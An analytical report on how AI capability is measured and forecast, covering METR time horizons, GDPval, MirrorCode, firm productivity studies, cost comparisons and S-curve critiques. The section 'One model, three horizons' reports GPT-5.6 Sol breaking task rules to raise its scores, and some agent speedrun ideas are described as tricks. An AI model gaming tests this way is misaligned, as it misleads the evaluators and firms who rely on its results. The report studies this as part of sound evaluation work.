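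The best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Experts rated 47.6% of its products as good as the human version or better. Ties counted in the model's favour, so a model equal to the professionals would score above 50%. If experts called a tenth of all comparisons a tie, for example, it would score 55% (calculated). The models most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions, although GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work more carefully raised its score by five percentage points.

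The GDPval scores of OpenAI's models had risen roughly in a straight line over time, which could be consistent with METR's exponential trend. With METR's average slope, each doubling of the time horizon raises the success rate on tasks near the horizon by about 15 percentage points (calculated), so a steady doubling produces a nearly straight line in the middle of the scale. The GDPval scores are therefore not enough to tell whether the underlying growth is linear or exponential.

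Experts took more than an hour to judge each comparison. If a firm needed one hour to check a seven-hour task, the formula for checked delegation would require a success rate of only about 15%, because running the AI costs little. But that threshold assumes the check is reliable, and two experts agreed on a comparison only 71% of the time.

GDPval also leaves out much of what makes office work hard. Each request comes with all the context a model needs, and the model doesn't have to talk to colleagues, use a company's own software or draw on unwritten knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that context, the models did worse. OpenAI has an interest in the results of its own benchmark, but a competitor's model ranked first.

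### Programs that take people weeks

METR's tasks rarely take people more than a day or two, so results on them are limited evidence about projects that last weeks. In *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) announced the first results from a benchmark of much larger tasks, which METR and Epoch AI developed together. The agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include tools for compressing files, encrypting data and analysing genetic information. The new version must give exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees.

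Most programming benchmarks let an agent spend $1 to $10 per task, even on tasks that would take a person weeks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a $2,600 run in which an agent worked for 19 days without human help. In a more successful run, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

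At 40 hours a week and $150 an hour, 2 to 17 weeks of human work would cost $12,000 to $102,000, or about 50 to 400 times as much as the agent's run. The range is wide because Epoch AI estimated the human time instead of measuring it. Seventeen weeks is about three doublings of two weeks, so on a trend that doubles every four months, the choice of estimate could move this result by a year.

Gotree is also only one task, so the result can't be read as a time horizon. The rebuilt program failed one of 2,001 tests, so under the strict rules it did not count as a complete solution. A firm might accept such a program, or might find that it needed the missing function.

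The models may have seen the original programs during training, since the code is public. Epoch AI tested for this and found that agents succeeded with some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed with others they had partly memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped. In July, Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 466* that the hardest tasks remained unsolved.

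MirrorCode's tasks suit delegation about as well as long tasks can. The original program defines everything the new one should do, and tests can check the result with almost no effort. Few projects in a firm come with such a complete specification, and writing one can take a large share of the project's time. The benchmark shows that length alone no longer stops agents from completing a task if the goal is clear and they can check their progress.

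### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

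Active developers had opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose use of AI had not changed in the same months. Their preferred model has roughly this form:

log(pull requests) = developer + month + 0.11 × (uses AI) + 0.025 × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

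The first two terms control for the developer's usual output and anything that affected the whole company that month. Starting to use AI is associated with an increase of about 12% (e^0.11), and the rest of the gain builds up with use. He and colleagues' main estimate is that, at the level of use in April 2026, the two AI terms together give 1.46 times the original output. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of a developer's AI-written lines is associated with only 1.7% more pull requests (calculated). Productive developers also write more code with AI, so the tools may not cause all of even that small gain.

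Two other statistical methods give average gains of only 14% and 18% from adopting AI, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The size of the gain is therefore less certain than its direction.

People may try to meet a public target without doing more work, for example by splitting one change into several. The researchers found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers worked only about one more day per month. However, bug fixes increased even more than new features, and the data cannot show whether developers were fixing old faults they finally had time for or new ones that AI had introduced.

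He and his colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, since it was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. That difference may partly explain why the study's results differ from those of METR's first trial, in which experienced developers worked on large, mature projects.

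A time horizon that doubles every four months would have grown almost sixfold in the ten months after the announcement (calculated). The developers' output grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2, though their company had a strong incentive to use the new models.

### Review became the bottleneck

The number of pull requests in the whole company grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were contributing, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by changing how it reviewed code:

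| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. These AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same author in the same month.

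The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which counts against a sudden fall in quality. But reversals reveal only errors that somebody notices soon, and code that works but is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for a year. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) summarises an earlier study of open-source projects by He and another group, in which the Cursor editor brought a temporary gain in speed and a lasting increase in code complexity.

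The company had in effect begun to delegate work to AI with a weaker check. This makes sense if the AI reviewer catches the AI author's errors. If both tend to miss the same errors, the reviewer adds less protection than its 84% coverage suggests, and the firm may not find out until a serious failure.

Open-source projects show a similar but less clear decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. The review rate for "fleet operators",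 the group with the strongest signs of automation, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These contributors already received less review than others in early 2024, before agents were in use.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without an explicit review. Contributors who had written little of the existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster than even core members did. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took longer to approve. Approval speed is therefore a poor measure of AI's benefit, because a project can approve changes faster by reviewing them less carefully.

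### From more code to more products

A finished product also requires more than code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Malo and colleagues report that the study also found more new applications in software marketplaces, but no matching rise in total use.

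Simple arithmetic can produce a gap of this size. Suppose that coding takes a share s of the work needed for a release and AI makes it k times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The output of releases is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − s + s / k)

An increase of 180% means k is 2.8. If coding made up 36% of the work, releases would rise by 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain (all calculated). This example can't explain the exact figures, because the real shares are unknown and 180% is the highest of the study's estimates. But it shows why doubling what AI can do in one step may hardly change the total, and why the next gains have to come from the other steps. The company that automated its code review was already trying this.

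Integration is one of those steps. A new program has to exchange data with the firm's other systems, follow its security rules and keep working when they change. Malo and colleagues cite SaaSBench, a benchmark in which agents still had difficulty configuring and connecting business software with many components. The costs they list for building a program instead of buying one are implementation, checking, moving data, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures. AI clearly lowers the cost of implementation. Its effect on the other costs is uncertain, and some could rise if a firm ends up with more code than its staff understand.

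Demand is a limit that better agents alone can't remove. If developers release twice as many applications but customers don't spend more time or money on software, the average new application has fewer users. Firms may still benefit from tools they build for themselves, which never appear in a marketplace. Marketplace data would then understate AI's effect, and counts of new code would overstate it.

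### Adoption and earnings

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share that use AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. If that growth were exponential, the share would double about every 28 months (calculated), several times more slowly than METR's time horizon. But this share is a poor measure of how much firms use AI, because a company where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one where agents write most of the code.

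Large companies have moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who saw any effect on operating earnings stayed at 37%. McKinsey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026 and weighted them by each country's share of world output.

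The share may have stayed flat because firms saved time without cutting costs or selling more, or because they spent the savings on the tools and on reorganising their work. Competition may also have forced them to pass the benefit on to customers. And the share counts firms that reported any effect on earnings, so it would not change if those firms later saw a larger one. The survey results are consistent with the long delays between adoption and productivity gains that Sarma and colleagues describe for electrification, but they could also mean that AI's effect is small.

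In an early sign of change, 32% of respondents to the same survey said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents (Malo and colleagues). These are self-reports, and a firm that skips one small subscription counts as much as one that replaces its accounting system. In national statistics, purchased software's share of US investment kept rising. Either the skipped purchases were too small to show up, or other software spending more than made up for them.

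### When an agent costs more than a person

METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) proposes comparing agents with people in dollars instead of hours. The method suits problems where the result can always be improved further, such as making a program faster. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find easy improvements cheaply and then run out of ideas, so the agent achieves more below this budget and the person achieves more above it.

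METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two in 82 steps. Two of the most successful contributors told METR that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours and cut training time by a total of 9.8%, or about 14 hours of work per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours for all the steps, which gave about 16 hours per 1% after correcting for estimates that tended to be too low. Assuming $150 an hour, METR rounded the human cost to $2,500 per 1%.

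Six AI models then worked on a recent version of the code, with budgets of up to $10,000 each for the model and its experiments. If g(E) is the percentage gain that an agent achieves after spending E dollars, its expenditure horizon is the value of E at which

g(E) = E / 2,500

Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300, the point at which the agent and a person would each have gained about 1.3%. The agent's final gain was only about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work would have produced a calculated gain of 4%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

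The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models, but those ideas provided only 50% to 60% of the speedup. Some of the ideas he would have rejected were tricks, such as stopping the training the first time the model reached the target. He called one of GPT-5.5's ideas the "coolest" of the batch and most of the rest "fiddling with knobs".

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

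| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents' gains level off early, so a person whose work is cheap overtakes them almost at once, while one whose work is expensive takes much longer. METR says it probably underestimated the human effort because it left out most of the time contributors spent thinking about and discussing ideas. It also believes its agents wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Cheaper experiments would be of limited help because the agents would still stop improving at about the same point.

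The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test the newest models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also did not measure people and agents working together, which is how most firms use AI. If agents one day improve a program as steadily as people do, and at a lower cost, the curves for people and agents will never cross and the expenditure horizon will be undefined.

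### Is a completed task getting cheaper?

Whether AI gets cheaper depends on whether the task stays the same. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen quickly. At He and colleagues' company, however, spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The cost per pull request rose from roughly $1.60 to $19 (calculated), although each pull request was also larger by the end.

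These findings are compatible. For a fixed task, the cost per success is

cost per completed task = (tokens used × price per token) / success rate

as long as the firm can recognise failures without extra cost. Better models raise the success rate and competition lowers the price per token. But developers respond by giving agents longer tasks, running several at once and letting them check their own work, all of which uses more tokens. A firm that wanted only last year's results could buy them for much less, while one that keeps using the best models on the hardest tasks may see its bills rise every month.

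Even the higher bill was small compared with wages. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $856 pays for less than six hours of an engineer's time. On gotree, the agent cost $0.37 to $3.14 per hour of human work it replaced. In the NanoGPT contest, Claude Opus 4.8 would have cost about $6,700 per 1% gain if it had spent its full $10,000, compared with $2,500 for a person (all calculated). Agents were far cheaper than people when the goal was fixed and tests could confirm each step, but more expensive when progress depended on finding new ideas.

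## January to August 2026: faster doubling, and tests that became too short

The time horizon was growing faster than before, even as firms were finding that better AI models brought only moderate gains. In January 2026, METR replaced its original tasks with a larger set, TH1.1. On these tasks, the horizon has doubled about every three months (89 days) since 2024, compared with about every six and a half months over the whole record. But the best models could soon do most of the new tasks too, and METR called the set "nearly saturated" in its progress report for December to February.

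### A larger set of tasks

METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 HCAST tasks. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors, or an agent could score well without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the rest.

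METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The move made little difference. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with Inspect.

Changing the tasks had a larger effect. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. None of these models had changed, but the new choice of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131. METR retested only 14 of its 33 models, so the two estimates cover slightly different sets of models, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (129 to 211 days for the old estimate and 107 to 161 for the new one).

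### Which years to count

The choice of starting year has a larger effect. The table gives the TH1.1 doubling time for three starting years and converts each to growth per year using 2^(365/D), where D is the doubling time in days. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 12 hours to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Only the doubling times come from METR.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 12 to 160 hours |
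|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 24 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 16 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 11 months |

Part of the difference comes from eight months in 2023 when the horizon barely grew. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March, and the version OpenAI released in November had one of 3.6 minutes. A trend line that starts in 2023 includes those months, but one that starts in 2024 leaves them out. Anyone who extrapolates the 89-day figure therefore assumes that no such pause will happen again.

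The 89-day figure also has the least data behind it, and METR published no confidence interval for it. The TH1.1 trend rests on 11 models that were the best available at release, and not all of them date from 2024 or later. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, or doubled about every three and a half months. METR also warned there that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

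### Horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The software should have chosen each curve only by how well it matched an agent's successes and failures, but it also penalised steep slopes, so the curves came out too flat. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a curve that is too flat falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). At 89 days per doubling, a 20% cut is about a month of progress (calculated).

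The table combines the January results with two later ones. The last column divides the top of each interval by the bottom.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top / bottom (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 3.6 min | 1.6 to 7.5 min | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32 to 106 min | 3.3 |
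| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 h | beyond the reliable range | |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction, so the newest of them are somewhat too high. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May and had added no newer model by early September. It did not add longer tasks (TH2) to the tests until November.

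### Why the intervals widened

METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't to estimate the model's horizon. None of the TH1.1 tasks takes a person much more than 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The results therefore put a firm lower limit on its horizon but only a weak upper one.

The 31 long tasks give only an imprecise measure of a model's horizon. As a rough calculation, suppose that they all took 16 hours and that success fell with task length at METR's average rate. A model with a 12-hour horizon would be expected to complete about 14 of them, and a model with a 24-hour horizon about 18. Doubling the horizon would therefore add only four or five successes, and luck alone could easily produce a difference of three.

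A single task can therefore change the result a lot. Before the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours, but Joel Becker of METR thought that adding or removing one task might have changed this to 8 or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model's horizon was about twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

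METR's analysis in March tried other reasonable ways to calculate the same horizon:

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Unpublished tasks, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

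In the second row, better results on short tasks surprisingly give a shorter horizon. This happens because strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve is flatter, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Without those failures, the model's 80% horizon would almost double, to more than two hours.

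The adjustment for task lengths addresses a different bias. METR calculated that 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. When estimates are this noisy, the tasks that appear longest tend to be those whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models that can do them. The size of the adjustment is very uncertain.

All these figures lie within the original interval of 5 to 66 hours. Even the lowest would set the trend back by only three and a half months at 89 days per doubling (calculated). But most of the alternatives shorten the horizon, and several affect the newest models far more than older ones. For instance, errors in task length made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. So the January doubling times are more reliable than the apparent jump in February.

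More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, as Lee points out. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to attempt it.

### One model, three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found a problem that longer tasks alone wouldn't solve. In some runs, the model broke the rules of the task to get a better score. It did so more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, and the horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

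| Treatment of runs that broke the rules | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | |

The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at 89 days per doubling and about two and a half years at 196 days. Excluding the runs removed all data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work (all calculated).

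A firm deciding whether to delegate should count these runs as failures, because it wouldn't get the work it had asked for. But the model might have succeeded if it had followed the rules, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

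The ECI supports that judgement, with a score of 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released a month earlier.

### Do other measures show the same speed-up?

The ECI is useful here because it doesn't depend on human working time. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores for each model, according to Epoch AI. A model gets a higher rating if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. For a mathematics index built on the same principle, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this formula:

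p = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models. METR's formula has the same form, with the logarithm of human time in place of b. Epoch AI instead estimates difficulty from the models' results, so errors in human times can't affect its index.

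Growth in the ECI also sped up. Epoch AI analysed 149 models released up to December 2025 and found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 (90% interval 6 to 11) and about 15 points a year afterwards (13 to 18). The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration in METR's original measurements, of 40% starting in October 2024.

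The faster pace held in the first half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored half a point above Epoch AI's trend line, which was at 162.0 on the day the model came out. No model released by mid-August beat that score, but gaps between records are normal. After o1 set a record in December 2024, more than three months passed before the next one.

Naam reports that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. At the earlier rate of 8 points a year, it would double every seven and a half months.

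The 50% horizon takes fewer ECI points to double. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 are 13.2 points and 3.6 doublings apart, or 3.7 points per doubling. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 give almost the same ratio. At 15 points a year, the 50% horizon would double about every three months, close to METR's 89 days (all calculated). These conversions use METR's horizons, so they can't independently confirm the 89 days, but they do show that the number of points per doubling stayed about the same while both measures sped up.

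A firm that needs 80% reliability should probably plan with the slower of these two rates. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, compared with a quarter to a sixth for earlier models. Part of that gap comes from the overly flat curves, and the gap narrowed again with Claude Mythos Preview.

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the length of the tasks that frontier models could complete doubled every 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend. But cybersecurity is one of the fields that METR's tasks already cover, so this result is little evidence about other kinds of work.

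### What made progress faster?

The leading explanation for the faster doubling is the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. For its April report, Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the early data for four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons and the mathematics index), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted nearly as well, and supporters of those curves dispute that growth is exponential.

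The ECI's speed-up in April 2024 is consistent with a jump that September, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI's earlier analysis fitted two lines that had to meet, so it could not show a jump. When a jump does occur, such lines meet before it. Epoch AI's separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models, extended backwards, cross about seven months before September (calculated).

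Progress on Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML is a programming benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up consist mainly of programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may have sped up less, or not at all, on tasks that a computer can't check.

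Some of the gain could be temporary. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that developers have been expanding methods that are expensive to scale, but from a very low starting point. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the compute for a training run, increasing it tenfold makes the whole run only 9% more expensive. A second tenfold increase adds 83% to the cost, and a third multiplies the cost by another 5.5 (calculated).

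Some developers may already have made the low-cost increases in reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for o3 used about 10% as much compute as the initial training, and a slide from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 implied about 100% for that model. If these increases had been the main cause of faster progress, progress should have begun to slow after that. The ECI shows no sign of a slowdown up to June 2026. But the compute estimates are rough, and other developers may have had more room left to expand than Grok's developer.

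Reasoning models also use more compute each time they attempt a task. Epoch AI can't separate the effect of this extra compute from that of reinforcement learning, because both changes came within the same few months. The WeirdML result doesn't separate them either, since a limit of five attempts would hold back both a model that benefits from long runs and one trained for other conditions.

Developers may also have trained their models on work that resembles the tests. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, including all five that remain from RE-Bench. Leaving out the published tasks makes little difference to most models' 50% horizons, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, mainly because the model did so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks.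 The ability seems real, because Claude Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, reward an agent for improving a measurable result.

AI's help with AI research can't explain how the speed-up began, because Popst estimates that the ECI accelerated at least 18 months before coding tools sped up researchers' work. That help could still have contributed later, and METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to the website Globaia.

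## 2026: the dispute over whether the curve is exponential

A doubling time helps a forecaster only if growth stays exponential. In 2026, critics argued that METR's data fit a curve that will soon flatten, that its statistical methods distort the horizons, that it timed too few people on unrealistic tasks, and that the time a task takes humans is a misleading scale for AI. Others looked at the same chart and expected growth to be faster than exponential.

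### An S-curve through the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the 50% time horizons:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here σ is the logistic function that METR also uses, and γ is a ceiling that the horizon approaches. The other two constants set how steep the curve is and when it rises. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling, and slows from then on. Kwa and colleagues had also tried such curves and reported an inflection point far in the future, but Ge's team found one on 6 June 2025.

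The difference probably comes from how the two teams measured errors. METR fitted its trend line by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being off by a factor of two counts as much for a two-minute horizon as for a two-hour one. Ge's team minimised squared errors in minutes, so the few newest models determine almost the whole shape. By that measure, the S-curve is typically off by 5 minutes and METR's exponential by 18 (calculated from the reported errors). Ge and colleagues accept that this comparison isn't fair, since METR did not fit its line to errors in minutes. They also tested each curve on the same models they had used to fit it.

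The single S-curve has failed because newer models have passed the limit it implies. The best horizon in June 2025 was a little under two hours, and the curve's ceiling is twice that, a little under four hours (calculated). Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the data, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks, although the lower end of its confidence interval was 1 hour 49 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 then had a horizon of 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16. METR had changed its tasks by then, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but both models would still exceed a ceiling raised by 55%, to about six hours.

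### Base models and reasoning

The paper's main model is more careful. It splits capability into what a model can do without reasoning and what reasoning adds:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each follow an S-curve over time, and the reasoning term applies only to reasoning models. Ge and colleagues estimated that the base term passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that the reasoning term would pass its own on 6 June 2026. In their account, larger models and more data drove the early growth until they became too expensive, and reasoning drove it after that. Without another breakthrough as large as reasoning, they forecast that the horizon will stay close to METR's forecast until about 3 July 2026 and then level off.

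Both forecasts were too low. If time horizons had doubled every 207 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, they would have reached about five hours (calculated) by July 2026, less than a third of what METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. If the two-part model's base term had nearly levelled off by the June inflection point, the model's ceiling is at most about twice its value at that point, or roughly ten hours (also calculated), and Claude Mythos Preview exceeds that too.

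These failures rule out the fitted curves but not S-curves in general, because refitting the same formula with the newer models gives a higher ceiling and a later inflection point. METR next tried to measure a horizon in June, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result looks like either a plateau or a leap, depending on how METR scores the runs that broke the rules.

Ge's team also proved a theorem about technologies whose effects multiply. If three technologies would each double capability every 21 months on their own, together they double it every seven months. When one levels off, the doubling time rises to 10.5 months. When a second does, it rises to 21 months, and when the last does, growth stops. A product of S-curves can therefore look exponential for a long time. But it can never get steeper on a logarithmic chart, because the logarithm of an S-curve never does. METR's line did get steeper in 2024,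 which the fitted model accounts for by adding reasoning as a new term when the first reasoning models appear.

Growth will continue only as long as new technologies keep arriving, and the curve can't predict whether they will. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this question, the most important one, is still open. They say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they still consider continued exponential growth plausible.

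### Why the early part of an S-curve looks exponential

The logistic function has a convenient property:

σ(x) = eˣ × (1 − σ(x))

An S-curve is thus an exponential curve multiplied by the share of the ceiling still left. When the horizon has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential. The table shows these shortfalls as delays for a horizon that initially doubles every seven months (calculated).

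| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3 days |
| 10% | 10% | 1 month |
| 25% | 25% | 3 months |
| 50% | 50% | 7 months |
| 90% | 90% | 23 months |

According to METR, the error bars on a model's time horizon have usually been a factor of about two in each direction. An S-curve falls that far below the exponential only when it reaches its inflection point. Data from several models together can reveal a smaller shortfall, but analysts don't know the true exponential in advance. They have to fit it to the same data points, and the fitted line tilts to follow the start of a bend.

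Evidence for a ceiling has to come from outside the chart, such as from limits on chips, electricity and money. Ge and colleagues attempt something like Moore's 1975 analysis by separating reasoning from base models, but their only measure of how much further reasoning can improve is the curve itself.

### How difficulty rises with task length

Nguyen and Fithian criticise METR's assumption that every doubling of task length lowers a model's log-odds of success by the same amount. METR's standard method estimates this amount separately for each model. Nguyen and Fithian's baseline uses one amount for all models, a variant METR had also tried. This baseline predicted results better than METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures.

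They then replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, called a spline:

log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log₂ t)

The function f converts the human time t into difficulty for AI. It is the same for all models and never falls as tasks get longer, but it can be steep in one range and flat in another. A fuller version borrows from item-response theory, the statistics behind many school and university exams. It gives each task its own difficulty, which may be higher or lower than expected from its length. It also accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family and for the tendency of repeated attempts to end the same way.

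Nguyen and Fithian tested these versions by leaving out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the results for those families from the rest. Both versions beat the baseline on all 12 measures. The curve f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

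According to the January note, METR used the simpler method because it wanted one that readers could understand, had too few tasks to estimate many more parameters, and runs about 300,000 fits to calculate its intervals. METR later tried splines, with a separate one for each model, but they did no better than the baseline. Nguyen and Fithian think their spline worked because all the models share it, so each part of the curve is fitted to far more data.

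The effect on the horizons is uneven. Most of the improvement comes from GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models.

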